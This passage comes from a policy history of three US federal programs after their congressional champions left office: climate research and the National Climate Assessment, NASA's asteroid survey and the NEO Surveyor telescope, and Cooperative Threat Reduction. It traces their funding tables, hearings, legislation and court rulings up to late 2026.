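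| Fiscal year | All agencies ($ million) | NASA's share ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 1,028 | 763 |
| 2000 | 2,291 | 1,589 |
| 2010 | 2,668 | 1,350 |
| 2020 | 2,677 | 1,597 |
| 2023 | 4,247 | 1,774 |

These totals are rough. Some of the early growth came from relabeling existing work, and more than half of the program's money in the early 1990s went to NASA's Mission to Planet Earth, whose satellites had many other purposes. Relabeling may also explain part of the jump after 2020. The National Science Foundation's figure rose from $267 million to $709 million in one year, and the Interior Department's from $41 million to $222 million, which is faster than research budgets normally grow. Even allowing for this, funding did not collapse after the champions lost their posts.

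### Research money without emissions limits

The research budget was spread across many agencies and their appropriations, which helped protect it because an opponent had to win many separate fights to remove it. It also helped that Congress was increasing science spending in general, and the National Science Foundation's budget doubled between 1985 and 2000. But Congress cut NASA's overall budget repeatedly in the 1990s, and the agency's Earth-observing system ended up far smaller than planned.

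Research also suited people who opposed action on emissions. The first Bush administration funded climate science generously while resisting limits on fossil fuels, and a White House memorandum released by accident suggested that officials should "raise the many uncertainties." A politician who stressed the uncertainties could support more research while putting off a decision. Ryan Meyer, who has studied testimony at climate hearings, called this "a win for both the scientists and the politicians." Nierenberg and Michaels had taken much the same position at the 1995 hearing.

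Limits on emissions had no such appeal, because they would impose costs on identifiable companies, workers and drivers. Clinton's measures fell far short of the Rio target. In 2003 the Senate voted 55 to 43 against a modest system for trading emissions permits, proposed by the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joseph Lieberman. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a larger one, which failed in the Senate under the threat of a filibuster.

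McCright and Dunlap blame the defeat of the Kyoto Protocol largely on conservative research organizations and the sceptics they promoted. This explanation probably gives too much weight to the change of majority. No Democrat voted against the Senate's warning in 1997. Democrats had controlled Congress until 1995, and the White House from 1993, without passing a limit on emissions, and had shown only modest support for a carbon tax in 1992. Even when they held their committee posts, Brown, Gore and Wirth had been better placed to win money for research than to persuade colleagues to accept higher energy prices.

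Congress passed climate spending more easily than limits on emissions. Between 1995 and 2015 federal spending on technology to reduce emissions more than doubled, and in 2022 Congress approved large tax credits for clean energy. The credits did not last as well as the research budget had; by August 2025, according to TerraDaily, a Republican Congress had begun to dismantle them.

### The court case of 2007

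The duty to publish assessments was easier to neglect than the research, because an administration could simply fail to produce one. The first assessment, which Gore had encouraged, appeared in 2000, so the next was due in 2004. Bush's officials planned a series of narrower reports instead.

Environmental groups sued, and on 21 August 2007 a federal court in California ordered the administration to comply with the Act. The court set a deadline of the end of May 2008, and the administration published an assessment that month. The program counts a fuller report from 2009 as its second National Climate Assessment. Bard College's *Suppressing the National Climate Assessment Is Illegal and Economically Unwise* cites the lawsuit, Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan, as a precedent for the present dispute.

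The plaintiffs did not need a friendly committee chair, because the law set a firm interval between assessments. A softer phrase, such as the "to the extent practicable" in Brown's asteroid bill of 1994, would have given the administration a much better defence. But by the time the court ruled, the assessment was almost three years late, and a whole presidential term had passed without one.

Later administrations published the third assessment in 2014, the fourth in two volumes in 2017 and 2018, and the fifth in 2023. The fourth came out under Donald Trump, so a president's hostility did not always stop the work.

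### The program since 2025

In Trump's second term the administration targeted the program's small central office, which had cost $8.1 million in 2020. In 2022 the office consisted of 25 contract staff and three employees on loan from agencies. A consultancy managed it under a contract with NASA, so the administration could disable it without asking Congress to repeal any law. The administration had cancelled the funding by 9 April 2025, according to Eos' *U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled* (2025). On 28 April it dismissed the hundreds of scientists working on the sixth assessment, according to Science News' *Losing a key U.S. climate report would hurt future disaster prep*.

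The program's website, the main public source for the earlier assessments, was offline by 2 July. The White House said that NASA would host them, but NASA then declined, according to *NASA won't publish key climate change report online*, an article on Space.com. Congress had required the government to write the assessments and submit them to Congress and the president, but NASA said it had no legal obligation to keep old ones online.

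In 1982 Gore could respond to a threat to climate research by holding a hearing, but in 2025 Republicans chaired every committee that could have held one. Some members of Congress had proposed restricting the program's money and others had proposed giving it more to do, so it had some supporters, but they were poorly placed to make the White House explain itself in public.

Some critics of the assessments wanted to rewrite them rather than abolish them. The Energy Department had recruited a group of sceptical scientists, the Climate Working Group, to review the effects of greenhouse gases. Emails described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What a Recent Court Win Reveals* show that officials also involved the group in a critique of the fifth assessment. The group's draft *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment* argued that the assessment broke the 1990 Act and that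 the government had to replace it. Environmental groups had earlier used the same law to force the Bush administration to produce an assessment.

The program returned in July 2026 under Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist who often criticizes climate science online. Waldman (2026) reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* that Wielicki had been asking his social media followers what the next assessment should include. In a recent post, he had called climate change an "imaginary problem", according to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*. The White House confirmed on 9 July that the program would resume, but work on the assessment was still halted, S&P Global (2026) reported.

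On 25 August, nearly three years after the fifth assessment was published, the program proposed amending it to warn that its highest-emissions scenarios were "implausible". Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, point out that the program proposed no similar warning for the most optimistic scenario. The complaint about the high scenarios has some merit, and Kopp (2026), a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* that they do not describe the expected future. But Kopp wanted the program to withdraw the whole proposal and settle the question in the sixth assessment, with proper documentation and peer review.

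Former leaders of the program objected too, in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026). A group of state attorneys general also objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026). By early December 2026, the program had apparently not announced a final decision on the amendment, and it had not published a sixth assessment.

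The research money is harder to follow because the agencies' published totals stop at fiscal year 2023. The administration has since reduced funding for climate research, according to CBS News' *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over "secret report" by "known climate contrarians"*, but there are no newer totals to show how much the whole program has shrunk.

The 1990 Act is still in force. The Congressional Research Service puts the deadline for the sixth assessment at 2027, although the assessment's original planners had expected to finish in 2028. If the deadline passes without an assessment, plaintiffs could return to court and cite the 2007 ruling. A judge could order the government to publish one, but might have less power over who writes it, because the clause that requires the assessment lists the subjects it must cover and leaves the choice of authors to the executive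 branch.

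## The asteroid survey after George Brown, 1999–2026

George Brown died in July 1999, while still serving in the House. NASA had by then committed to the one-kilometre survey, but no law required it, and the search ran on a few million dollars a year.

Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who had held the 1998 hearing on asteroids, became the survey's main advocate. He was an unlikely successor because he had used his hearings in 1995 to attack climate research of the kind Brown supported. But as chairman of the House space subcommittee, he could call a hearing on asteroids, which Brown could no longer do after 1994. Bart Gordon of Tennessee, the subcommittee's ranking Democrat, supported him, and Richard Obermann, a professional staff member for the Democrats, stayed on through the change of advocate. It probably helped that Rohrabacher had taken up the subject more than a year before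 Brown died.

### The hearing of October 2002

Rohrabacher spent a couple of years trying to arrange a second hearing. When he held it, on 3 October 2002, another of his committees was working on the Iraq war resolution, and he warned the witnesses that he would have to go back and forth between the two. He and Gordon both credited Brown with starting Congress's interest in asteroids.

Astronomers had found 619 of the roughly 1,000 large asteroids, slightly ahead of schedule, although Congress had provided only $3.5 million for the work in each of the previous two years. The harder question was whether to look for smaller ones. Morrison explained that an asteroid a few hundred metres across could not ruin harvests worldwide, but could flood cities all around an ocean if it fell in one. Rohrabacher, whose district was on the coast, said it would be more comforting to know about the objects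 that could destroy Southern California. Joseph Burns, an astronomer at Cornell University, presented a National Academy of Sciences recommendation that NASA and the National Science Foundation share the cost of a large new telescope that could find 90 percent of the objects wider than 300 metres.

Edward Weiler, who ran space science at NASA, called a wider search premature. He testified that nobody yet knew how many smaller asteroids there were, and that nobody without a stake in the answer had compared one big telescope with several small ones or with a space telescope. He also asked why the limit should be 300 metres and not 100. These were fair points, and Morrison, too, wanted a careful study before anyone chose a size. But NASA had appointed a team to study the technical options and told it not to consider changing the goal.

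Weiler also argued that NASA was a space agency and should take part in a further search only if it required a spacecraft. Since NASA funded and coordinated the existing American searches, this would have left no agency clearly responsible for the new one. Gordon answered that NASA's mission statement included protecting "our home planet", according to the committee's summary, reprinted in TerraDaily's *Earth In Never Ending Game Of Cosmic Roulette With Asteroids* (2002).

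NASA's scientific priorities were an obstacle, as was money. Weiler counted $1.6 billion in past and planned NASA spending on missions to study comets and asteroids, hundreds of times the survey's annual cost. The agency was interested in asteroids as scientific objects, and a catalogue of dangerous ones offered less new science. Brown had met the same preference in the early 1990s. Rohrabacher held a chairmanship and had a friendly ranking member, but a second hearing, like the first, could not oblige NASA to start a new survey.

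### A law named after Brown

In June 2004 Rohrabacher introduced the George E. Brown Near-Earth Object Survey Act, but the House took no action on it. That December astronomers calculated that the asteroid now called Apophis, about 350 yards wide, would pass very close to Earth in April 2029, at a distance now estimated at less than 20,000 miles. Rohrabacher reintroduced the bill in March 2005 and cited the coming flyby in its favour.

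The new version directed NASA to survey near-Earth objects at least 100 metres wide and authorized $20 million for each of fiscal years 2006 and 2007. The committee added it late to a meeting on 17 May 2005 that was mainly about NOAA, and approved it by voice vote without amendment. The proceedings, in the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), are short and friendly. Gordon called it a good bill and thanked Rohrabacher for "giving it a good name". Rohrabacher, a Republican, had named it after the Democrats' late chairman, which made it awkward for Democrats to object, though there is no sign that any of them wanted to.

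This bill did not become law by itself either, and Congress instead put the survey into the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, a much larger bill that became law on 30 December. By then the threshold had risen to 140 metres, and the survey section no longer included the $20 million. *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), in the US Code, requires NASA to "plan, develop, and implement" a survey, with the goal of cataloguing 90 percent of these objects within 15 years, or by the end of 2020. The act also gave NASA one year to recommend how to do the survey and propose a budget.

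In its report on Rohrabacher's bill, the committee stated that the bill contained no unfunded mandates. It was referring to a law that protects states, local governments, tribes and companies from costs Congress imposes on them, but does not cover federal agencies. The survey was still an unfunded mandate for NASA. Keeping the $20 million in the bill would not have guaranteed the money, but it would have given the survey's supporters a specific amount to press appropriators for.

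NASA's report to Congress recommended no option and proposed no budget, and the agency said it had no plans beyond the existing search. At a hearing in November 2007, when Democrats controlled the House, a NASA witness was due to testify that the agency would be pleased to do more if the president and Congress directed it to. The opening statement, published by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2007), replied that Congress already had. It also praised Rohrabacher, now in the minority, as "an effective catalyst for action", although NASA was not carrying out the law Congress had passed.

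### From $4 million to $150 million

The best account of the program's funding is *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), by a space policy specialist at the Planetary Society, an advocacy group that has long lobbied for asteroid searches. It compares what NASA requested each year with what the program received. From 2016 the totals include the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that NASA crashed into a small asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit.

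| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) | DART's share ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | – |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | – |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

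Rohrabacher's bill would have authorized $20 million a year from 2006. The program first received that much in 2012.

Dreier traces the first two large increases in funding for asteroid searches to presidents' plans for astronauts. In 2009 a committee appointed by the Obama administration judged NASA's program to return people to the Moon unsustainable and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one possible destination. In its 2011 budget request, released a few months later, the administration cancelled the Moon program and requested five times as much for asteroid searches, explaining that the objects might be "destinations and resources" for exploration. In its 2014 request, the administration doubled that amount and proposed moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, so NASA would first need to find a suitable one.

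The first increase is harder to attribute to a single cause, because NASA's request cited both the new plans for astronauts and a National Research Council study from early 2010 that showed what larger budgets could achieve. Either might have been enough. The second increase is better evidence for Dreier's explanation, because the study was then three years old while the plan to capture an asteroid was new. But after NASA dropped that plan in 2017, the search budget did not fall back to its old level. The astronaut plans probably started the growth but were not needed to sustain it.

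The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, on 15 February 2013, which many people would credit instead, can't have made much difference to the amount the program received for 2014. Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request by then, and the program had received everything NASA asked for in the previous two years. The explosion may have made the request easier to approve, since Congress had not yet acted on it. More than 1,000 people were injured, and *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, an article on SpacePolicyOnline, says the explosion "galvanized interest" in the threat. The object was only about 18 metres wide, far smaller than those Congress had ordered the survey to find.

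Members of Congress had the clearest influence on DART. They began paying for it before NASA formally proposed it in its 2019 budget. Dreier thinks this was mainly because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the mission, was about to run out of planetary missions. Unlike the survey, DART had a workforce in one state whose delegation could fight for it. But DART tested how to deflect asteroids and did not help find them, and in 2019 it received more than three-fifths of the money. The search received $59 million that year.

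Dreier's account of the increases names no individual member of Congress, not even Rohrabacher. Rohrabacher's law gave NASA a duty it could cite once the agency had its own reasons to spend more, but for five years the law brought in almost no money.

### Rohrabacher's defeat and the delayed telescope

Rohrabacher lost his seat in November 2018, when the Democrats won back the House. The program's funding doubled in fiscal year 2019, which had already begun, and in September 2019 NASA announced that it would pursue a space telescope to carry out the survey. NASA had made its 2019 budget request long before the election, so neither event shows that his absence was harmless, and the following years are a better test.

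The telescope, now called NEO Surveyor, had grown out of a 2016 proposal for an infrared camera. Dark asteroids reflect little visible light but glow in infrared as the Sun warms them. A telescope in space can also find objects that the Sun's glare hides from ground observatories. Without NEO Surveyor, NASA had little prospect of meeting the 2005 goal. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that about 45 percent of 140-metre objects had been found by April 2025, up from 24 percent in September 2014.

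In May 2021 NASA expected the mission to cost between $896 million and $991 million over its lifetime and to be ready for launch in the first half of 2026. But NASA had not given the project all the money it requested for that fiscal year. For 2023 NASA had projected that the project would need $174.2 million, but it received $90 million. Managers put off work on the spacecraft and renegotiated contracts, which alone added $136 million to the cost. When NASA formally committed to the mission in November 2022, it estimated the cost at $1.6 billion and set a launch deadline of June 2028.

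The inspector general attributes this to a long-standing disadvantage inside NASA. Planetary defence, the agency's name for this work, is applied science, and it competes for money with missions that scientists find more exciting. Weiler had similar priorities in 2002. The loss of Rohrabacher is a weaker explanation, because he had been in Congress throughout the years when NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search.

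Congress remained interested in the law after Rohrabacher left. In 2017, while he was still a member, it had added a requirement for annual progress reports. In 2022, a new NASA authorization directed the agency to prioritize NEO Surveyor and to keep reporting until it had found 90 percent of the objects. But as in 2005, Congress told NASA to do the work without ensuring that the project had enough money, and the project still had a shortfall for 2023.

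Auditors did some of the work a champion might otherwise have done. In 2014 the inspector general found a single official running a loose collection of research projects and recommended a formal program. NASA officials used the recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. In 2020 the inspector general urged NASA to work with Congress and request the money to meet the 2005 goal. NASA agreed and committed funding to the telescope for 2023. Because the law set a percentage and a date, auditors could easily show that NASA was behind, whoever was in Congress.

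Advocacy groups also helped during the funding shortages. The National Space Society and the Planetary Society wrote jointly to the House Appropriations Committee, and the National Space Society later thanked the committee for providing enough money to avoid "catastrophic damage" to the project.

### The telescope's later sponsors

In January 2025 the estimated chance that a newly found asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose above 1 percent. It peaked at 3.1 percent in February, before further observations ruled out a collision. The House space subcommittee held a hearing on planetary defence on 15 May, shortly after the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24 percent and its science funding by 47 percent.

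Nobody at the hearing argued against the survey. According to the Space Foundation's *U.S. House Committee on Science Space and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee* (2025), the subcommittee's Republican chair, Mike Haridopolos of Florida, stressed the support of both parties. The full committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin of Texas, complained that NASA had catalogued only 44 percent of the objects nearly 20 years after the law. The senior Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Zoe Lofgren of California, warned about the budget. Lofgren, who was on the same subcommittee in 2002, is one of the few links to Rohrabacher's hearing.

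The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reports that George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked whether NASA should be spending more on asteroids. Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, testified that NEO Surveyor was within budget and might launch as early as the fall of 2027. Staying within budget did not fully protect the mission from cancellation, since the White House was reportedly planning to cancel the Roman Space Telescope, which was also on budget and might launch in 2026.

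A week later, in a letter dated 22 May 2025, four Democratic senators asked appropriators for at least $320 million for NEO Surveyor in 2026. They were Mark Kelly of Arizona, Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff of California, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. The letter lists the project's partners and their locations, including the University of Arizona, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and companies in California and Colorado. The survey now had a local constituency, as DART had. New Mexico is not on the list, so the contracts do not explain Luján's signature.

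In its detailed request for 2026, the White House sought $266.3 million for the telescope, even though it also proposed to end a mission to study Apophis after the 2029 flyby. Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, which was $33.7 million more than the White House requested and $20 million less than the senators wanted. In votes on 8 and 15 January 2026, the House and Senate also rejected the proposed cut to NASA's science as a whole.

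For 2027 the administration again proposed a deep cut to NASA. The House Appropriations Committee rejected it and specified at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). In November the Senate's appropriators recommended slightly more for NASA than the House committee's $24.4 billion (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). In early December Congress had still not settled the final amounts, and the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

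Meanwhile, NASA (2026) announced on 26 October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. The senators' letter gave September 2027 as the intended launch date, and NASA has formally committed to launching by June 2028. The agency expects the telescope to take 10 to 12 years to reach 90 percent, so NASA will probably meet the goal set for 2020 between 2037 and 2040.

### Which kinds of dependence the survey outgrew

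Until 30 December 2005, NASA could have dropped its asteroid goal by revising its own strategic plan. On that date the survey became a legal duty that only Congress could remove, so it no longer needed a champion to establish it. The duty remained in force despite NASA's refusal to plan for it, four changes of majority in the House and Rohrabacher's defeat.

Yearly funding came later, in two stages. By 2012, when NASA requested and received $20 million for them, the ground-based searches no longer depended on their champions. The telescope reached that point no earlier than November 2022, when NASA committed to building it, and it was still short of money then. The 2026 request is the most persuasive evidence of this change, because it came from an administration that was trying to cut NASA's science budget almost in half. But much of the telescope's present support may fade after launch,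 when the contractors finish their work. The survey will then need operating money for a decade or more, and the people requesting it will have fewer jobs to cite in its favor.

It is much less clear that the survey can do without a defender. When Congress rejected the cuts proposed for fiscal year 2026, it was protecting NASA's science in general, and nobody had singled out the asteroid search. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*, a guide for its volunteer lobbyists, describes the program as having only a "tenuous hold" on its larger budget. In May 2025 the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor, and two internal reviews in 2023 had not changed that. If a future budget proposed ending the survey, it would mostly be up to members of Congress and outside groups to defend it. No member has yet had to do so alone, as Gore did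 for the carbon dioxide program in 1982.

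## Threat reduction after Nunn and Lugar, 1997–2026

Sam Nunn retired from the Senate in January 1997, a few months after winning the 1996 extension. Richard Lugar then became the main defender in Congress of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), the Pentagon program the two had created. He was at a disadvantage because the Armed Services committees authorized the program's money every year and he sat on Foreign Relations.

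Nunn's retirement had no visible effect on that money. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress authorized $364.9 million for fiscal year 1997, the last budget it wrote with Nunn in the Senate. It then authorized the Clinton administration's full request in each of the next three years: $382.2 million, $440.4 million and $475.5 million. The worst cut of the decade came while Nunn was still a senator. In 1995 the House Armed Services Committee, under its new Republican majority, reduced the request for 1996 from $371 million to $200 million, and the two chambers compromised on $300 million. The same Congress banned the program from housing former Soviet officers or cleaning up military sites, which Nunn and Lugar had persuaded an earlier Congress to allow.

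### Lugar's fights with the House

For several years the main dispute was over a plant at Shchuch'ye, Russia, to destroy chemical weapons. The House Armed Services Committee cut its funding for 1998 and 1999, and the Senate restored it both times. For 2000 the House refused to fund the plant at all and wanted the program to improve security at Russia's chemical weapons stores instead. The Senate gave in, though the program's total funding was not cut. For 2001 the Senate gave in again, this time with a total $15 million below the request. It is hard to know how much of the Senate's support was due to Lugar, because the Senate had also approved the full request in 1995, when Nunn was still there to argue for it.

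Certification also caused trouble, especially the condition about complying with arms control agreements. George W. Bush's administration, which took office in January 2001, gave Russian openness and compliance more weight than Clinton's had. Clinton's officials had raised complaints about these issues with Moscow in private, without tying them directly to the program's goals. The more seriously a president took the conditions, the more he risked being unable to certify Russia honestly and having to stop the work.

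A waiver avoids this by letting the president go ahead without certifying. Analysts and members of Congress disagreed about whether he should have one. Supporters could repeat Joe Biden's 1991 argument that the aid helped the United States, not the Soviet Union. Sceptics thought a waiver meant that conditions that had won votes for the program were no longer binding.

### The cut of 2001 and the Baker–Cutler report

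In January 2001 an Energy Department task force led by the former senator Howard Baker and the lawyer Lloyd Cutler warned that someone might steal weapons or nuclear material in Russia and sell them to terrorists or hostile states, a danger it called "the most urgent unmet national security threat to the United States today". A few months later Bush's first budget cut CTR by nearly 10 percent, to $403 million, and took more than $100 million from the Energy Department's nonproliferation programs. The administration also began reviewing all such aid to Russia.

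Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, writes in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* that the funding returned after the Baker–Cutler report. He has the sequence right, since CTR received $416.7 million for 2003 and $450.8 million for 2004. But the report came out before the cut, and the administration reduced the budget despite its warning. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the administration's own review explain the reversal better. After the attacks, nearly everyone who followed the subject connected Russia's poorly guarded weapons with terrorism, and the review then concluded that most of the programs worked well. The report probably helped supporters make their case once people were frightened enough to listen.

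The administration restored the money but changed what it paid for. Its request for the Shchuch'ye plant, which Congress had refused to fund in 2000 and 2001, rose to $200.3 million for 2004, nearly 45 percent of the program's budget. Over two years, funding to destroy Russian missiles, bombers and submarines fell from $133.4 million to $57.6 million.

Lugar's influence on the budget is easiest to see in 2007. The plant was nearly finished, and the administration proposed no new work to replace it, requesting only $348 million for 2008. Lugar tried to add $100 million to secure dangerous pathogens. The Senate agreed to half of that as part of an $80 million increase, and the final law authorized $428 million, 23 percent more than the request. The House had voted to add $50 million, so the program would probably have gained something without Lugar. But the House wanted most of its increase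 for the plant, while much of the final increase went to the biological work Lugar had asked for.

### Beyond the former Soviet Union

Lugar also waged a long campaign to let the program work outside the former Soviet Union. In 2002 he proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $50 million of its CTR money on urgent dangers elsewhere. The Bush administration supported him and the Senate agreed, but the House objected and negotiators removed the provision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The next year the administration asked for the same authority. Many House members objected again, but this time the compromise allowed the $50 million for short-term projects only. The administration first used this authority in mid-2004, to help Albania destroy its chemical weapons.

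Congress removed the short-term limit in the defence authorization act for 2008, added $10 million for new projects, and asked the National Academy of Sciences how to expand the program. By fiscal year 2016 CTR could operate in Africa, the Middle East, Southeast Asia, China, India, Pakistan and Afghanistan, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Budget Estimates*. The expansion took Lugar more than five years, even with the president's support, but nothing he did for the program after 1996 mattered more, because the program already had permission to work elsewhere when the work in Russia ended.

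### Two predictions in May 2012

On 8 May 2012 Lugar lost the Republican primary in Indiana by about 60 percent to 40. The winner, the state treasurer Richard Mourdock, had Tea Party support and openly scorned bargaining with Democrats. During the campaign, opponents attacked Lugar for working with Barack Obama, who had travelled with him to Russia, Ukraine and Azerbaijan in 2005 to inspect the program's progress.

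Digges (2012), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, asked two people what Lugar's defeat would mean for the program. Mark Helmke, a senior aide to Lugar, had written the night before the vote that he feared "the end of Nunn-Lugar". Afterwards he said the program had "no single congressional champion" to counter anti-Russian politics. Kenneth Luongo, president of the Partnership for Global Security, a Washington research group, thought the program was "institutionalized sufficiently that it is not likely to disappear", but he expected it to be harder to keep in the public eye once its namesake had left Congress.

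Luongo also pointed to possible successors. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California had supported the program since joining the Senate in 1992, and two House members, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jeff Fortenberry, had founded a caucus on nuclear security in 2008. Nunn, in *Statement by Former Senator Sam Nunn*, called Lugar one of the world's "most effective and tireless champions" on these dangers and said he looked forward to continuing their work together. From January 2013, neither man would have a vote in the Senate.

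### Why the work in Russia stopped

The agreement that gave American contractors legal protection in Russia was due to expire in June 2013. Russia had renewed it in 1999 and 2006. In mid-2012 the United States offered a draft that kept most of the original terms, but Russia announced on 10 October that it would not sign.

Russian officials complained that those terms made Russia responsible for accidents during American-funded work, even those Americans had caused. A Russian insider quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Reducing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2012) called the agreement "thoroughly discriminating". American specialists visited secret Russian sites, while Russians had no similar access in the United States because they were not paying for anything there. Russia could also now afford the work itself, and its leaders disliked being treated as recipients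 of charity. Lugar was still in the Senate when they decided, and these complaints had little to do with who was in Congress.

On 14 June 2013, three days before the expiry, the two governments agreed to continue some projects under a 2003 agreement that European countries used for nuclear clean-up in Russia. The Russian Defence Ministry dropped out, which ended joint work on destroying missiles, guarding warheads and eliminating chemical weapons. The Energy Department could still help secure nuclear material, convert research reactors to safer fuel and dismantle submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* argued in 2014 that the change was smaller than it looked, because most of the old Soviet missiles and bombers were gone. Dvorkin gives Washington's count of eliminated weapons as 902 land-based missiles, 684 submarine-launched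 missiles, 155 heavy bombers and 33 submarines.

The conflict in Ukraine then ended any prospect of new projects. The Energy Department and Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, had agreed in December 2013 to do more together, but they started nothing new after Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014. The House passed a defence bill that would have blocked money for threat reduction in Russia until the government certified that Russian forces had left Ukraine and that Russia was obeying two arms control treaties. Helmke had worried about this kind of attack. The final law left out the certification requirement and allowed the Energy Department's main security work to continue until 2018, even though Lugar had left the Senate almost two years earlier.

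Russia made that permission worthless in late 2014, when it told the United States that it would no longer accept help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, blamed both sides in Arms Control Wonk's *Nunn-Lugar, R.I.P* (2015), writing that Vladimir Putin and majorities in both houses of Congress now thought the programs unnecessary. He was right about the mood in Congress, whose next defence bill barred the Energy Department from spending nonproliferation money in Russia unless the energy secretary decided that a waiver was in the national interest. Russia had already refused the help by then, so a champion in the Senate might have softened the ban but could not have made Russia accept the money.

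### The budget since 2010

The figures below cover only the Pentagon's program. They mix authorizations, appropriations and requests, so small differences between years mean little.

| Fiscal year | CTR total ($ million) | Type of figure | Biological work ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 424.1 | Authorized | 169.1 |
| 2011 | 522.5 | Authorized | 209.0 |
| 2012 | 508.2 | Authorized | 229.5 |
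| 2013 | 519.1 | Requested | 241.0 |
| 2014 | 581.5 | Budget | 320.0 |
| 2015 | 365.1 | Budget | 256.8 |
| 2016 | 358.5 | Authorized | 264.6 (requested) |
| 2022 | 344.8 | Appropriated | – |
| 2023 | 351.6 | Appropriated | – |
| 2025 | 296.1 | Enacted | – |
| 2026 | 282.8 | Appropriated | – |
| 2027 | 221.3 | Requested | – |

In 2010 and 2011 the program was still paying to move Russian warheads by rail to safer storage or dismantlement, with about 48 trainloads planned for 2011. Most of the funding increase that year went to biological security and a new effort to secure nuclear material around the world. By 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much on threat reduction outside the former Soviet Union as inside it.

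The 2014 budget, the first that Congress wrote without Lugar, was the largest in the table. It probably includes $60 million that the Pentagon moved into the program to fight Ebola in West Africa. The program also helped destroy Syria's chemical weapons, which had to be removed from the country first because of the civil war.

A large part of the 37 percent budget cut in 2015 was money for missile and chemical weapons projects in Russia that no longer existed, so the cut alone does not prove Helmke's prediction. Another $71 million of the reduction came from a project to guard Jordan's border, which was nearly finished. The biological work shrank much less and became most of the program. Its share of the money for 2016 was nearly three-quarters by the yearly figures, but nearly 60 percent according to the Congressional Research Service's own summary.

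That money paid for secure laboratories in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, safety equipment in about a dozen African and Asian countries, and a network to detect outbreaks in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam. It also helped open the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia. Most of these countries had never made biological weapons. The director of the agency that runs the program argued that terrorists were now looking beyond the former Soviet Union and could make weapons from germs found in ordinary laboratories. Some members of Congress wondered whether this was still the Pentagon's job. In 2009 the House Armed Services Committee had supported the biological work but told the program not to neglect nuclear and chemical dangers.

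Cooperative Threat Reduction appropriations changed little in dollars from 2016 to 2023, though inflation reduced what they could buy. White House budget office records on OpenOMB's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account* pages for 2022 and 2023 show appropriations only slightly below the 2016 figure. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 Security Cooperation Justification Book* lists $296.1 million for 2025, 16 percent less than in 2023.

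### The sponsors after Lugar

Other members took up the subject within months of Lugar's departure. In May 2013 Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill calling for a plan to expand threat reduction in the Middle East and North Africa. Fortenberry, whom Luongo had named as a possible successor, introduced a similar bill in the House. Congress put much the same provision into the defence authorization act for 2014, so neither bill had to pass on its own. The administration sent a plan to the committees but did not publish it.

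A year later Congress gave the program a new legal foundation, the Cooperative Threat Reduction Act, on which the Pentagon still relies. It is part of the defence authorization act for 2015, which left out the House's certification on Ukraine. Congress passed it 18 years after Nunn left the Senate and two years after Lugar did, so it is better evidence for Luongo's argument than any one year's budget.

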